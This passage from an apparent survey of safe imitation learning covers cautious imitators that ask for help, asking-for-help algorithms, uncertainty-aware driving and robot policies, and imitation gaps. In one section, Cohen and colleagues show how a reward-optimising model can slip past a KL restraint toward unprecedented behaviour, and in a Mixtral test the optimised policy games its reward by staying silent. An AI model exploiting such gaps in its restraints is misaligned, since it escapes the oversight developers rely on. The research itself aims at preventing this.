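The bound falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In the two-model example with t = 100, it is below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound over such a short run. The imitator's own probability for an action is at most the demonstrator's, and when it asks, the demonstrator chooses, so the total probability of any action can at most double. For example, if the second model is the true one, the demonstrator goes left 20% of the time, and the imitator goes left 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 34% of the time. Over 100 steps, the probability of a bad event can grow by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Either way, the guarantee is useful mainly for things the demonstrator would practically never do. The chance of having dropped the true model, up to α/w, must be added to either bound.

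The imitator did much better than its bounds in a toy example, where it learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. It had 531,441 models and ran for 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions, while the query bound was above 10⁴⁴ because α was set to 10⁻¹⁴. No client ever left because of bad recommendations. The theorem guarantees that questions eventually become rare, but it doesn't explain why they became rare so quickly here.

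### Why an ordinary Bayesian imitator is a weak restraint

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models by posterior weight instead of taking the minimum, so it never has to ask. This usually does little harm if the system samples its actions from the average. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where another system pursues a reward and the imitator serves only to restrain it. Developers often train language models this way, using reinforcement learning to increase the reward and a penalty to keep the model close to an imitator trained on human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows large if the new policy often takes actions that are very improbable under the imitator.

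In an unfamiliar situation, an average over models of the demonstrator has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because the data have not ruled them out. For any model of the demonstrator, there is a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event happens and then maximises the reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. If simpler models get more prior weight and the twin's description is 20 bits longer, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. Ordinary sampling would almost never reveal the twin, but an optimiser can adopt its behaviour for a single penalty of about 14 nats (20 × ln 2), and continuing adds almost no further penalty.

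Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator whose set of models includes every computable one. The penalty for near-maximal reward has an upper limit, which is lower when the reward, the event and the target value have shorter descriptions. This limit doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

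They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that served as both the imitator and a simulated student. The optimised policy wrote the teacher's lines and received more reward for more positive replies from the student. With a penalty budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, and continued silence added little to the penalty. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original teacher better than the optimised one 89% of the time.

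The experiment shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that a human teacher would hardly ever show. The theoretical argument also depends on the highest-reward behaviour usually being simple. The experiment does not show this, and Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified it.

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the restraint. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy whose penalty for departing from the imitator stays within a given limit also stays within that limit when measured against the demonstrator. The optimised system has to ask for help when it finds no permitted action. They did not test this, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator.

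Robots that choose among sampled actions, as SentryVLA does, have a mild form of the same problem. Picking one of ten samples can make an action at most ten times as likely, so a one-in-a-million action stays rare. A search over millions of samples could make that action likely.

### Avoiding catastrophe by measuring distance

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of distance instead of the posterior. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and every action carries some probability of an irreparable mistake. The aim is that, as the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

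They first prove that this is impossible in general. In their example, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer in one section. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. If each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving all million steps. The mentor always knows the correct action and is certain to survive.

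The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class of limited complexity, which rules out an independent choice in every section. And if the agent copies what the mentor would do for a similar input, the added risk must be at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose an action using a weighted set of candidate policies, whose weights depend on how well they have predicted the mentor's answers.
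2. Find the nearest earlier input for which the mentor gave that same action.
3. If it is too far away, ask. Otherwise, take the action.
4. Also ask at random from time to time, to keep updating the weights.

The second step takes the proposed action into account, which the unfamiliarity scores described earlier mostly don't. Suppose a mentor has always stopped the robot at the edge of a table, and the policy now proposes to keep moving there. A plain distance score stays low because another view of that edge is familiar. The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues would ask the mentor for help, because the mentor has never told the robot to keep moving there.

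*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the result to agents whose actions affect later situations and that must also do the task well. They prove that the number of questions and the total shortfall compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than T, without any resets. But the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of input dimensions, which is only slightly more slowly than T when n is large. For a million steps, leaving out constants, this is about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with 100. The embeddings in robot policies often have hundreds of dimensions or more.

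Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that an initial set of demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions, since their agent currently learns everything by asking.

### Which assumptions hold for real robots

Most of these proofs assume that the true demonstrator is among the candidates. In the two-model example, if the demonstrator never goes left, the imitator still goes left without asking 20% of the time. If all the models share a mistake, they agree, so the imitator doesn't ask. Cohen and colleagues (2021) concede that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real demonstrator. A longer list of candidates is more likely to contain a close match, but it usually leaves less prior weight for each model, which loosens the bounds. Judah and colleagues also analyse experts outside the candidate set, but the extra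 loss can then include the best candidate's error rate multiplied by T³.

The proofs also assume that the expert answers within the same time step, before anything changes, which is unrealistic for a driver in a moving car. The bounds compare the learner with the expert, so they don't guarantee safety if a person who suddenly has to take over acts badly.

Computing the posterior is feasible in the restaurant example because it splits into 12 separate probabilities with three possible values each. Nobody can compute it for all the policies a large neural network could represent. Plaut and colleagues avoid the posterior, but their 2024 algorithm needs a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 (a standard measure of complexity) and an accuracy of 0.01, the list is guaranteed only to have no more than about 10³⁶ policies. They also need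 exact distances, which the 2025 work compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

Practical detectors approximate parts of these methods. An ensemble roughly stands in for the models that the cautious imitator keeps, and EnsembleDAgger asks for help when the members disagree. The worst-score planner by Filos and colleagues comes closest to taking the minimum, although it normally picks the path whose lowest score is highest instead of asking for help. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all relevant explanations of the data. Kernel-variance heads and conformal query control resemble the distance rule, but nobody has shown that their distances limit the risk of an action. Predictors trained on past failures have no counterpart in these proofs, which concern learners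 that must avoid such failures from the start.

The minimum rule also works poorly for continuous actions. Suppose two ensemble members choose steering angles from bell curves centered half a degree apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The curves overlap by only about 1%, so the imitator would ask for help about 99% of the time, even though the difference hardly affects the car. The variance of the angles would stay small, because it depends on how far apart they are.

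The distance-based proof from 2025 also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of the world. Like the worst-score planner, the minimum rule and the distance rule can both miss a falsely detected pedestrian. The minimum rule can miss it because the models may all predict braking, and the distance rule can miss it because the mentor may have braked on the nearest earlier inputs.

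## Policies that receive uncertain inputs

The methods described so far mostly take the observation as given and assess whether the policy's response to it is reliable. If the observation itself may be wrong, something in the system has to allow for the error. For example, a car's detector may report a pedestrian 20 metres ahead with a confidence of 0.3. Engineers can treat such an input in four ways:

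1. Discard every detection below a confidence threshold.
2. Pass the confidence to the policy as part of its input.
3. Leave the policy as it is, but calculate how much the possible error in the input could change the action.
4. Train the policy on inputs with similar errors, so that it learns to rely on them less.

A threshold is simple, but every setting causes errors. If the confidence is well calibrated, 300 of every 1,000 pedestrian detections with a confidence of 0.3 are real people. A threshold of 0.5 removes all 1,000, so the car ignores 300 people, while a threshold of 0.2 keeps them all, so the car brakes for 700 shadows. Developers of safety-critical systems usually prefer false detections to missed ones, because a policy cannot react to a pedestrian that the detector has dropped. The frequent unnecessary braking and swerving that result can also be dangerous.

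### Confidence on a bird's-eye grid

Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Through Ghosts*, pass the confidence to the policy in a form they call Soft BEV, where BEV stands for bird's-eye view:

1. Lay a grid over the area around the car, seen from above, with a separate layer for each kind of object or road feature.
2. Write the detector's confidence into the cells that each detected object covers. The doubtful pedestrian fills its cells with 0.3, and a clearly visible car fills its cells with a value near 1.
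3. Feed the grid, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "go left" to a convolutional network. The network outputs a few points along the path ahead, and a simple controller turns them into steering and throttle.
4. Train the network to output the points that the expert's path went through.

The expert was an automatic driver in the CARLA simulator with access to the true position of every object, so it drove through false detections and stopped for real ones. On a grid of only zeros and ones, a false pedestrian and a real one could look identical, and the training data would then contain contradictory actions for the same input. Confidence values help the network tell them apart, but because the expert knows the true positions, it never demonstrates caution towards a doubtful detection.

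Bühler and colleagues recorded 175,000 training frames in one simulated town. They added "ghost" objects near the car with a probability of 10% and drew a confidence for every object, usually low for ghosts and high for real ones. They tested the policy in a second town, where a ghost typically lasted two or three frames. The comparison policy used the same network but learned from perfect inputs without ghosts.

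| Policy and input | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration | Jerk | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid, perfect inputs | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 0% |
| Ordinary grid, ghosts present, confidence ignored | 3.2 | 2.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Ordinary grid, ghosts present, threshold on confidence | 4.0 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 5% |
| The same, with shifted confidence scores | 3.9 | 2.5 | 21.0 | 5% |
| Soft BEV, ghosts present | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.4 | 5% |
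| The same, with shifted confidence scores | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.3 | 5% |

When the policy treated every ghost as real, it drove about a quarter more slowly and less smoothly. With Soft BEV, it drove as fast and as smoothly as it did with perfect inputs. But the threshold alone recovered 0.8 of the 1.0 metres per second lost, so passing on the confidence values added only a little in this test. Soft BEV's advantage was slightly larger when Bühler and colleagues shifted the score distributions, a change that a threshold set in advance can't adjust to.

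The collision rates point the other way, since the two settings with no collisions were the one with perfect inputs and the one where confidence was ignored. The paper's text describes both settings as noise-free, but its table marks the second as noisy, which fits the low speed in that setting. A car that brakes for every false detection also brakes for every real pedestrian, so it may well be safer. Bühler and colleagues caution that the collision figures have little statistical significance. The success rates they report elsewhere are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 runs per setting, and a 5% collision rate would then mean two collisions. If two equally safe drivers had two collisions between them in 40 runs each, one driver would have both about half the time.

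It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the confidence values. Unlike the comparison policy, the Soft BEV policy both received confidences and trained with ghosts. The experiments didn't include a policy that trained with ghosts but received only zeros and ones, which would have separated the two effects.

The policy performed well even when the ghosts in the test differed from those in training. It completed 97.5% of runs when ghosts appeared with a probability of 5%, and 95% when the probability was 50%. Bühler and colleagues also replaced the artificial scores with those of a real detection network, which used a simulated laser scanner. With 32 laser beams, 5% of Soft BEV's runs ended in a collision, compared with 10% for an ordinary grid with a threshold of 0.5. With 64 beams, the rate was 5% for both. The detector was poor at finding distant pedestrians, but this probably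 mattered little at such low speeds. In a separate test, a policy that received only objects within 18 metres still completed 97.5% of its runs.

Soft BEV relies on the detector being less confident in false detections than in real ones. Bühler and colleagues explicitly exclude anomalies for which this isn't true. If a detector assigns a confidence of 0.95 to a photograph of a person on the side of a bus, the grid contains 0.95 and the policy will probably brake. Bühler and colleagues also assume that the detector misses nothing important. If it misses a pedestrian, the grid contains only zeros there, as it would for an empty road.

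### Planners that receive map and class uncertainty

More recent driving systems pass on other kinds of uncertainty. Many cars now build a map of the road from their cameras as they drive, and the edges on that map can be wrong in rain or on a sharp bend. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, train the mapping part of such a system to predict a position μ and an error scale b for each coordinate of every map point. The loss for a coordinate whose true value is p is

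loss = log(2b) + |p − μ|/b

If the errors at similar points average 0.4, the loss is lowest when b is 0.4, so training moves b toward the map's typical error in that kind of scene. The planner's network receives b along with the map and proposes several possible paths. A final check also uses b, and rejects any path that enters the uncertain zone around a road edge or is likely to hit something.

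Yang and colleagues added this to two existing planners and tested them on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. With the planner VAD, collisions fell from 0.23% to 0.17%, and the rate at which the planned path left the drivable area fell from 1.39% to 0.80%. With SparseDrive, collisions fell from 0.10% to 0.07%, and departures from the drivable area fell from 1.06% to 0.88%. Some of VAD's improvement may have come from the collision check, which Yang and colleagues borrowed from SparseDrive. But estimating map uncertainty alone cut VAD's departures from the drivable area by 27%.

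These tests use recordings, so the car never follows the path the planner proposes for the next three seconds. If the planner drifts slightly off course in one scene, it starts the next from the human driver's position, so its errors cannot compound. Rejecting uncertain areas also gives no guidance in heavy rain if every possible path crosses one. *SUPER-AD* (2025) similarly trains a planner to avoid uncertain regions as well as undrivable ones. Yang and colleagues describe it as the first planner to account for uncertainty while using one trainable network to get from camera images to a path, although Soft BEV came five years earlier.

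In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) instead let the planner control a simulated car, so its errors carry over to later steps. Their system predicts where other road users will go, then plans around those predictions. They compared two predictors with nearly identical networks. One, HAICU, also receives the probability that each object belongs to each class, such as car or pedestrian. Class matters because a cyclist and a pedestrian at the same spot are likely to move differently.

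The planner in this case solves an optimisation problem rather than learning by imitation. The car must stay outside a region that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. This region is enlarged to account for the size of the two vehicles. For a predicted position with the same standard deviation σ in both directions, a probability of 95% requires a margin of 2.45σ, which is 1.2 metres if σ is 0.5 metres and 4.9 metres if σ is 2 metres. The car can therefore drive too close to others if the predictor underestimates σ, and may have to swerve or have no path at all if the predictor overestimates it.

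Shah and colleagues report that the system with HAICU generalised better to complex driving scenarios. On a dataset with class probabilities, HAICU's most likely prediction over three seconds was off by an average of 0.63 metres, compared with 0.72 for the other predictor. But nuPlan, the benchmark for the driving test, contains no class uncertainty, so it is hard to attribute the better driving to the class probabilities themselves. HAICU may instead have learned better-calibrated predictions.

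### Carrying sensor noise through the network

An engineer who can't retrain a policy can still calculate how sensitive its action is to errors in the input. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, replace every number in a trained network with a mean and a variance. The calculation starts from the known noise of the sensor and moves forward one layer at a time. For a unit that adds up its inputs with weights wᵢ and a constant c,

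mean = Σ wᵢ × μᵢ + c  and  variance = Σ wᵢ² × vᵢ

where μᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of each input. Consider a unit that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour to detect an edge. If each pixel has a noise variance of 2, the difference has a variance of 4. The next operation in most networks sets negative values to zero. If the average difference is 20, the value passes through almost unchanged, with its variance of 4. If it is −20, the result is zero with practically no variance, and the noise goes no further through this unit. If it is 0, the result has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 1.36. The variance that reaches the steering angle therefore reflects only noise that affects the steering.

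Loquercio and colleagues combine this with dropout to include uncertainty about the network's weights. Each dropout run gives a mean and a variance, and the total variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means, as for an ensemble. *Coherent Moment Propagation*, described earlier, also carries a variance through a policy, but that variance comes from the weights instead of the sensor.

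Loquercio and colleagues tested their method on a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. The method's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted variances match the actual errors, was −1.0, compared with −0.72 for dropout alone and −0.89 for noise propagation alone. A network trained to predict its own variance reached −1.1, but its steering angles were less accurate. Their method needed no retraining, because they also choose the dropout rate after training, by trying 20 values on data with known answers.

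This network never drove a car, but in another test the uncertainty estimate did affect behaviour. A small network corrected the physical model of a simulated drone, and the system ignored the correction when its variance was more than five times the average. This reduced the tracking error by 2% on a circular flight path and by 8% on a figure of eight. The drone network learned a physical correction rather than an expert's actions, so even this test is only indirect evidence about imitation.

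The method treats the values in the network as independent of each other. If two units carry the same noisy value with variance v, their sum has a true variance of 4v and their difference has none, but the method gives 2v for both. A more basic limitation is that the size and form of the error must be known in advance. Camera noise of two grey levels fits this well, but a falsely detected pedestrian doesn't, because the error is in whether the object exists. The calculation takes 20 passes per image, which limited the steering network to about ten images a second.

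Sampling is more flexible when the error is not a simple bell curve around each number. *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation* (2022) draws several samples from the output of a drone's uncertain perception network and feeds them to a controller trained by imitation. The spread of the resulting commands then reflects the uncertainty of both the perception network and the controller. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) uses a similar step inside a single policy, which encodes each observation as a mean and a variance and samples from that distribution.

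### Redrawing an unfamiliar image

Samples can also help with images unlike any in training. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, treat such an image as an uncertain view of a familiar scene. Their example is a small robot car that drives through corridors, with a network that predicts when a planned series of steering actions will lead to a collision:

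1. Train a variational autoencoder on images from the training building.
2. In a new building, encode the current image and draw several samples from the resulting distribution of codes.
3. Decode each sample into an image. The results look like the training building, because the decoder has only learned to draw that.
4. Predict the time to collision for each redrawn image, using a different version of the prediction network each time.
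5. Ask for help if the average time minus β times its standard deviation is below two seconds.

If β is 2 and the average is five seconds, a standard deviation of one second gives 5 − 2 = 3, so the car continues. A standard deviation of two seconds gives 1, so it asks for help. A carpet in a new colour may change the redrawn images without changing the predicted collisions, so the standard deviation stays low. An unfamiliar obstacle may be redrawn as a box in one image and open floor in another, so the predictions disagree. This is why McAllister and colleagues call the method task-aware.

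The evaluation used images that a real remote-controlled car had collected in a second building. The table shows the percentage of crashes that would be averted if the car drove itself for a given share of the time, assuming that a person who takes over always prevents the crash.

| Signal | 50% by itself | 70% by itself | 90% by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the image alone | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
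| One prediction network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| One network, redrawn images | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble, redrawn images | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

The unfamiliarity score did worse than asking for help at random, which would prevent roughly half the crashes if the car asked half the time. The ensemble made a much larger difference than redrawing the images, which helped by about two percentage points when the car asked for help often and not at all when it drove by itself 90% of the time.

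The method also relies on the encoder to interpret images unlike those it was trained on. If the encoding leaves out an unfamiliar obstacle, every redrawn image shows an empty corridor, so the predictions agree. In a simulated test, the uncertainty did rise when traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, came into view, but McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed.

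*Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective* (Tai, Yun and colleagues, 2019) redraws images for an actual imitation policy, but uses the results to choose between actions. The policy trained on images from a simulated town by day, after rain and at sunset, and then had to drive there in heavy rain. A second network redraws each rainy image in several of the training styles. For each version, the policy outputs an action and an estimate of that action's variance, which it learned from how much the expert's actions varied for similar inputs. The car takes the action with the lowest estimated variance.

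Tai and colleagues report better driving than with earlier methods, especially among moving cars and pedestrians. But if the redrawing removes a pedestrian from one version of the image, the policy's uncertainty may be lowest for that version, because driving along an empty road is easy, and their method would then choose it. McAllister's method compares the versions instead, so it would probably detect the disagreement and request help.

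### Training on noisy inputs

The least demanding of the four approaches adds artificial errors to the training inputs and lets the policy adapt. It needs no confidence values and no extra computation while the robot works. But the same noise can represent two different things that require different actions.

Adding noise to an input while keeping the expert's original action teaches a policy to tolerate sensor errors, but not to recover from real deviations. If a sensor error records a van as half a metre too far left when it is in the middle of the lane, the original action is still correct, but if the van really is too far left, it should steer back. Pomerleau's shifted images for ALVINN taught recovery because he corrected the steering as well. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026), which trains a first policy on noisy copies paired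 with the original actions, notes that such copies cover more situations but provide no recovery actions.

Even for sensor errors, the results are mixed. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes training a policy on both clean and noisy observations, with the noise level as an extra input, which combines noise training with passing the uncertainty to the policy. At run time, the policy received clean observations, and this training did not appear to help a robot clean a table. The test concerned differences between training datasets, so it does not show how the policy would have performed with noisy sensors.

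Training with too much noise can also make a policy work less well. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that some policies trained with a wider range of position errors learned overly conservative behaviour and performed poorly.

Some policies tolerate moderate errors in their inputs. *OA-WAM* (2026) tests a robot policy that uses estimated object positions and orientations. In one group of simulated tests, the policy succeeded 88.5% of the time with errors of 1 centimetre and 5 degrees, 86.3% with twice those errors, and 79.5% with errors of 5 centimetres and 20 degrees. *FOCI Policy* (2026) also describes a gradual decline in performance as position errors grow. These tests measure how much error a finished policy can tolerate, but they don't show how it handles a doubtful reading.

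### The anchor law

Malili offers an explanation for one simple kind of input, the measured position of an object that a robot arm has to grasp. During a demonstration, a person who can see the object steers the arm towards it. After a second or so, the arm's own position therefore provides a clue to where the object is. Malili calls this clue a proprioceptive anchor, since proprioception is a robot's sense of its own position. A policy trained on noisy readings learns to combine the anchor with the reading:

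estimate = anchor + α × (reading − anchor), where α = V/(V + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in the reading, and V is the variance of the anchor's error. This is the standard way to combine two independent measurements, with more weight on the more accurate one. If the anchor is typically wrong by 6.5 millimetres and the reading by 12, α is 42/(42 + 144) = 0.23. A 10-millimetre shift in the reading then moves the policy's estimate by only 2.3 millimetres.

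Statistics has long had a similar formula for regression on noisy measurements. V is difficult to determine. The classical approach estimates it from the demonstrations by fitting a linear model that predicts the object's position from the arm's. In Malili's main task, that model was wrong by about 30 millimetres, which gives α = 900/(900 + 144) = 0.86. The trained diffusion policies had an α of 0.23, as if their anchor were much more accurate than the linear model. Malili had predicted the classical values in advance and looked for another way to determine V only after that prediction failed.

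The solution was to measure α in a policy trained with 12 millimetres of noise, solve the formula for V, and use that V to predict α at other noise levels. Malili recorded each of the following ten predictions before training the policies that tested it. In the "Square" task the robot fits a square nut onto a peg, and in "Can" it moves a can. The plain network predicts chunks of actions directly, without diffusion.

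| Task and policy | Noise in training | Measured α | Anchor law | Classical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, plain network | 6 mm | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Square, plain network | 24 mm | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Square, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Can, plain network | 6 mm | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Can, plain network | 24 mm | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
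| Can, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 mm | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 mm | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Can, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

The average error was 0.025 for the anchor law and 0.37 for the classical estimate. All ten of the anchor law's predictions were within the tolerance Malili had set in advance, though the prediction for the diffusion policy on Square at 6 millimetres only narrowly was. The comparison somewhat favours the anchor law because, unlike the classical estimate, it starts from a measurement of a similar policy. Malili also notes that the tests could not rule out other smooth curves through the same starting point.

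Malili's measurements don't fit the alternative explanation that the policies had no anchor and simply overestimated the noise. Overestimating the noise would pull every estimate towards the object's average position, even when the reading was exact. With α = 0.25, the estimate for an object 40 millimetres from the average would be 30 millimetres off. Overestimated noise would have produced a bias of 37% to 75% of the object's distance from the average, but Malili measured only 0.3% to 5.2%.

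The amount of training data also affects α. With 12 millimetres of noise, the plain network had an α of 0.60 after 200 demonstrations but only 0.36 after 50. With fewer demonstrations, the network can fit the training positions more closely than it can predict new ones, so it relies too much on the anchor. A policy may therefore discount its sensor most when it has seen little data, which is when it should rely on the sensor most.

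### Why the protection fails when the robot acts

A low α protects against a faulty sensor only if a person has steered the arm. Once the policy controls the arm, the arm's position depends on earlier readings, because the policy used them to steer. If the camera is misaligned and every reading is off by 10 millimetres, the policy's first estimate is off by 2.3 millimetres. The arm then moves towards that wrong place, and its new position seems to confirm the error. In a simplified version where the anchor always equals the previous estimate, the error grows to 4.1 millimetres at the second decision, 5.4 at the third and 9.3 at the tenth.

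Malili tested this with constant offsets of 10 millimetres. In all 15 policies that met the conditions set in advance, the final aim shifted by more than α predicted. Eight policies followed the wrong reading essentially all the way, and the other seven followed it partway. The results only partly confirm Malili's prediction that all 15 would follow it fully.

The policies that followed false readings only partway were not necessarily safer. When Malili moved the real object and gave the plain networks correct readings, their aim shifted by almost the same amount as it did with false readings. The networks trained with the most noise followed the real object only 60% to 81% of the way. This weaker response limited the effect of a false reading but also made them miss the object. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, so some of those may have kept partial protection against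 false readings.

This lack of response lowers success when readings are accurate. On the Can task with perfect readings at test time, diffusion policies trained on clean readings succeeded in every run, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise succeeded in 88%, 65% and 22% of runs, respectively. With 12 millimetres of fresh noise at each step, noise training did not help diffusion policies either, as no noise-trained group did better on average than the policies trained on clean readings. Policies trained on clean readings already perform fairly well with such noise, probably because executing actions in chunks averages out errors that change quickly. Plain networks did benefit on the Square task, where noise training raised success by 17 to 30 percentage points under the same conditions.

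Malili then used α to predict the success rates of diffusion policies at two new noise levels before running them. With perfect readings, the predicted rates were 76% and 40%, and the measured rates were 76% and 38%. But a curve based only on the amount of training noise would have predicted almost the same values, so the experiment does not show that a low α causes the failures.

The evidence comes from a preprint by a single author, who states that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the text and code under the author's direction. All the robot experiments ran in simulation, with two training runs per setting. The policies received the object's position as numbers, with artificial noise drawn from a bell curve. Real camera errors depend on the viewing angle and on what blocks the view, and they often persist from one image to the next. The formula for α remains untested on policies that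 work directly from images. The argument about constant offsets is more general, because it requires only that the policy's own actions determine the arm's position.

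## Why robustness to uncertain inputs has stayed limited

In 2020, Bühler and colleagues called work on robustness to uncertain inputs "still relatively limited". They described only one earlier method, a 2013 training scheme by Czarnecki and Podolak for inputs with known errors. Czarnecki and Podolak had not shown how to use it with image-processing networks or for path planning. Bühler and colleagues' assessment was broadly fair, though they overlooked Tai and colleagues, who had redrawn rainy images for a driving policy a year earlier.

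Researchers have since built planners that use estimated map errors, controllers that sample from an uncertain perception network, and policies that train on noisy readings. These methods pass the uncertainty on or help the policy tolerate it. None of the experiments described so far tested whether a policy had learned from demonstrations to reduce the uncertainty before acting, for example by slowing down until it could make out an unclear shape. Each group also studied a different kind of error and used a different test, so the methods are hard to compare.

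The remark is therefore somewhat out of date for planners that receive a confidence value, but it still seems right for policies that must learn caution from demonstrations. Although a few examples can't prove that such work is rare, there is good reason to expect it, because the expert usually knows more than the learner and so never shows what to do when unsure.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to open one of two doors. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong one gives −10, and looking behind them first reduces the reward by 0.5. An expert who already knows the right door opens it immediately. Over many demonstrations, the expert opens each door about half the time and never looks.

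A learner that can't tell the doors apart but copies the expert's choices perfectly opens each door half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, whereas looking first would give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. More demonstrations don't help, because the expert never looks first in any of them. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem either, because no policy without the expert's knowledge could imitate these demonstrations any better.

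A good policy learns the same even split at the fallen branch, where either side is fine. Neither an ensemble's disagreement nor the cautious imitator by Cohen and colleagues would distinguish the two cases, because the cases differ only in what the expert knew when choosing, which the recordings don't contain.

Partial information doesn't remove the problem. If a sensor makes the learner 90% sure that the left door is the correct one, opening it has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, which is still worse than looking. Opening a door immediately is better only if the learner is more than about 95.5% sure. But in such situations, the demonstrations show the expert opening the left door 90% of the time, the right door 10% of the time, and never looking. A learner that copies those frequencies picks the correct door 82% of the time, for an expected value of −0.98.

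A car that receives confidence values, as in Soft BEV, has the same difficulty. Suppose the expert's path reaches 10 metres ahead on a clear road and 2 metres ahead if there is a pedestrian. Bühler and colleagues trained their policy to minimise the absolute distance from the expert's points. For detections with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.3, the median, 10 metres, minimises the expected loss, so an ideal learner drives on as if nobody were there. Squared error would give the average, 7.6 metres. Neither result depends on how bad a collision would be, because the loss only measures distance from the expert's path. New readings may resolve the doubt in time as the car approaches, but nothing in the demonstrations trains it to wait for them.

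### What imitators do without the expert's information

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the expert's policy and the learner's. They prove that the best imitator averages the expert's action probabilities over all situations that look the same to the learner, provided the learner can represent any policy based on its own observations.

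Averaging can do harm even when no single mistake is serious. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The expert knows which end has the goal. The sensible policy for the learner is to pick a direction, walk to that end and turn round if the goal isn't there. The imitator averages the expert's choices, so it steps left or right at random until it sees an end. In a corridor that extends 20 squares each way, with a view of one square, the sensible policy takes 39 steps on average and the imitator takes about 380.

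Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, tested tasks much like the two doors. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) In Tiger Door, the agent must reach a goal and avoid a hazard, and it can detour to press a button that reveals which is which. In Frozen Lake, the expert knows where the ice is weak and walks straight across, but the learner can't see the weak patch and should walk round the lake. The agent loses 2 points for each step, gains 20 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting the hazard. The table shows the average reward.

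| Task | Expert with full information | Best policy with the learner's information | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 |

In Tiger Door, the missing information by itself lowers the score by only 4 points, because pressing the button loses few points. Imitation lowers it by another 56, because the learner goes straight to a possible goal without pressing the button. These imitators learned as in DAgger, but the expert's labels didn't help, because an expert that already knows where the goal is never recommends pressing the button.

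Warrington and colleagues also built a driving version in the CARLA simulator. In half of the runs, a child runs out from behind a parked truck. The expert knows whether the child is there, so it slows down only if necessary and otherwise drives at the speed limit. The imitator can't see behind the truck. It learns to keep going and brakes only when the child appears, which can be too late. A careful driver would slow down for every such truck, but the expert never does when the road is clear.

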